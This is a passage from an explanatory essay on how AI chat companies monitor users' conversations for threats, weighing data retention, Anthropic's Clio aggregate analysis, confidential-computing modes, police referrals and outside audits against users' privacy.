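| Outside audit | Users, from errors the company would ignore or hide | None |

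Short retention would have made little difference to detecting the Tumbler Ridge attacker's first account, since OpenAI's system flagged it while it was in use. It would matter much more for someone who spreads one project over a year. Companies also tend to keep flagged material longer. In 2025 Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven. That makes sense for tracking offenders, but it gives the least privacy to innocent people whom the monitor flags by mistake. A court can also order a company to preserve chats that it would otherwise delete.

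Searching users' histories only after certain triggers protects people from reviewers but not from hackers or litigants, because the company still has to store the histories. It could instead start storing a user's history only after a trigger. That would protect users who never set off a trigger much better, but investigators would have no record of the earlier months of preparation, which threat assessors most want to see.

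Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) is the best-developed example of aggregate analysis. A model first summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Clio drops groups that contain too few users and runs a final check for any remaining private information. An analyst might learn that many people are asking for help with remote job applications, without learning who they are.

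Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts that were producing spam for search engines from similar prompts. It also used Clio to find mistakes in its filters, which had flagged people asking for help with their own résumés and players of *Dungeons & Dragons* asking about combat. Aggregate analysis can therefore reduce false alarms as well as find operations. But someone still has to identify the spammers to close their accounts. The man asking about the judge would never appear in the results, because the minimum group size hides individuals.

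A stronger design prevents the company from reading the chat. In May 2026 Meta introduced a WhatsApp mode in which its AI processes conversations inside hardware that Meta can't see into. Christakis considers this real confidentiality, unlike a promise not to look, but notes that a company that can't see a conversation can't step in to prevent harm. The model still reads every message, so it can refuse a request or suggest a crisis line. A monitor could in principle run inside the same hardware and end the chat, but it couldn't alert a reviewer or compare accounts without weakening the confidentiality.

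Customers whose data the provider doesn't retain are in a similar position. The provider can check each request as it arrives, block it, and perhaps count how many looked dangerous. But it can't reread the requests later to learn whether they belong to one project or whether the customer had a good explanation. Anthropic has also excluded such customers from Clio. Many of them are businesses that keep their own logs, so the provider could require them to monitor their own use. Otherwise it has to trust them or withhold its riskier abilities from them, as OpenAI may do with its most permissive security models.

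Appeals work well for bans because the company can restore an account. They are less useful after the company reports a user to the police, because officers may already have visited the user or a court may already have ordered custody. The user may not know about the report. Telling users before reporting them would let innocent people explain, but it would also warn anyone planning an attack.

Audits offer the most protection relative to the detection they give up. Companies don't publish their error rates, but an auditor could measure them. The auditor could read all of OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals in a quarter, and a random sample of 1,000 flagged accounts would show the share of mistaken flags to within about three percentage points. This would require reading private conversations, and the first part of Christakis's study finds that companies already disclose too little about the outsiders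 who see chats for purposes such as safety auditing. Some commentators also want an independent commission to screen cases before the police receive them. That could correct a company's tendency to report too much or too little, but more people would read the conversations.

Auditors who check only flagged accounts can't find the attackers a monitor missed, and those attackers are too rare to find by sampling unflagged accounts.
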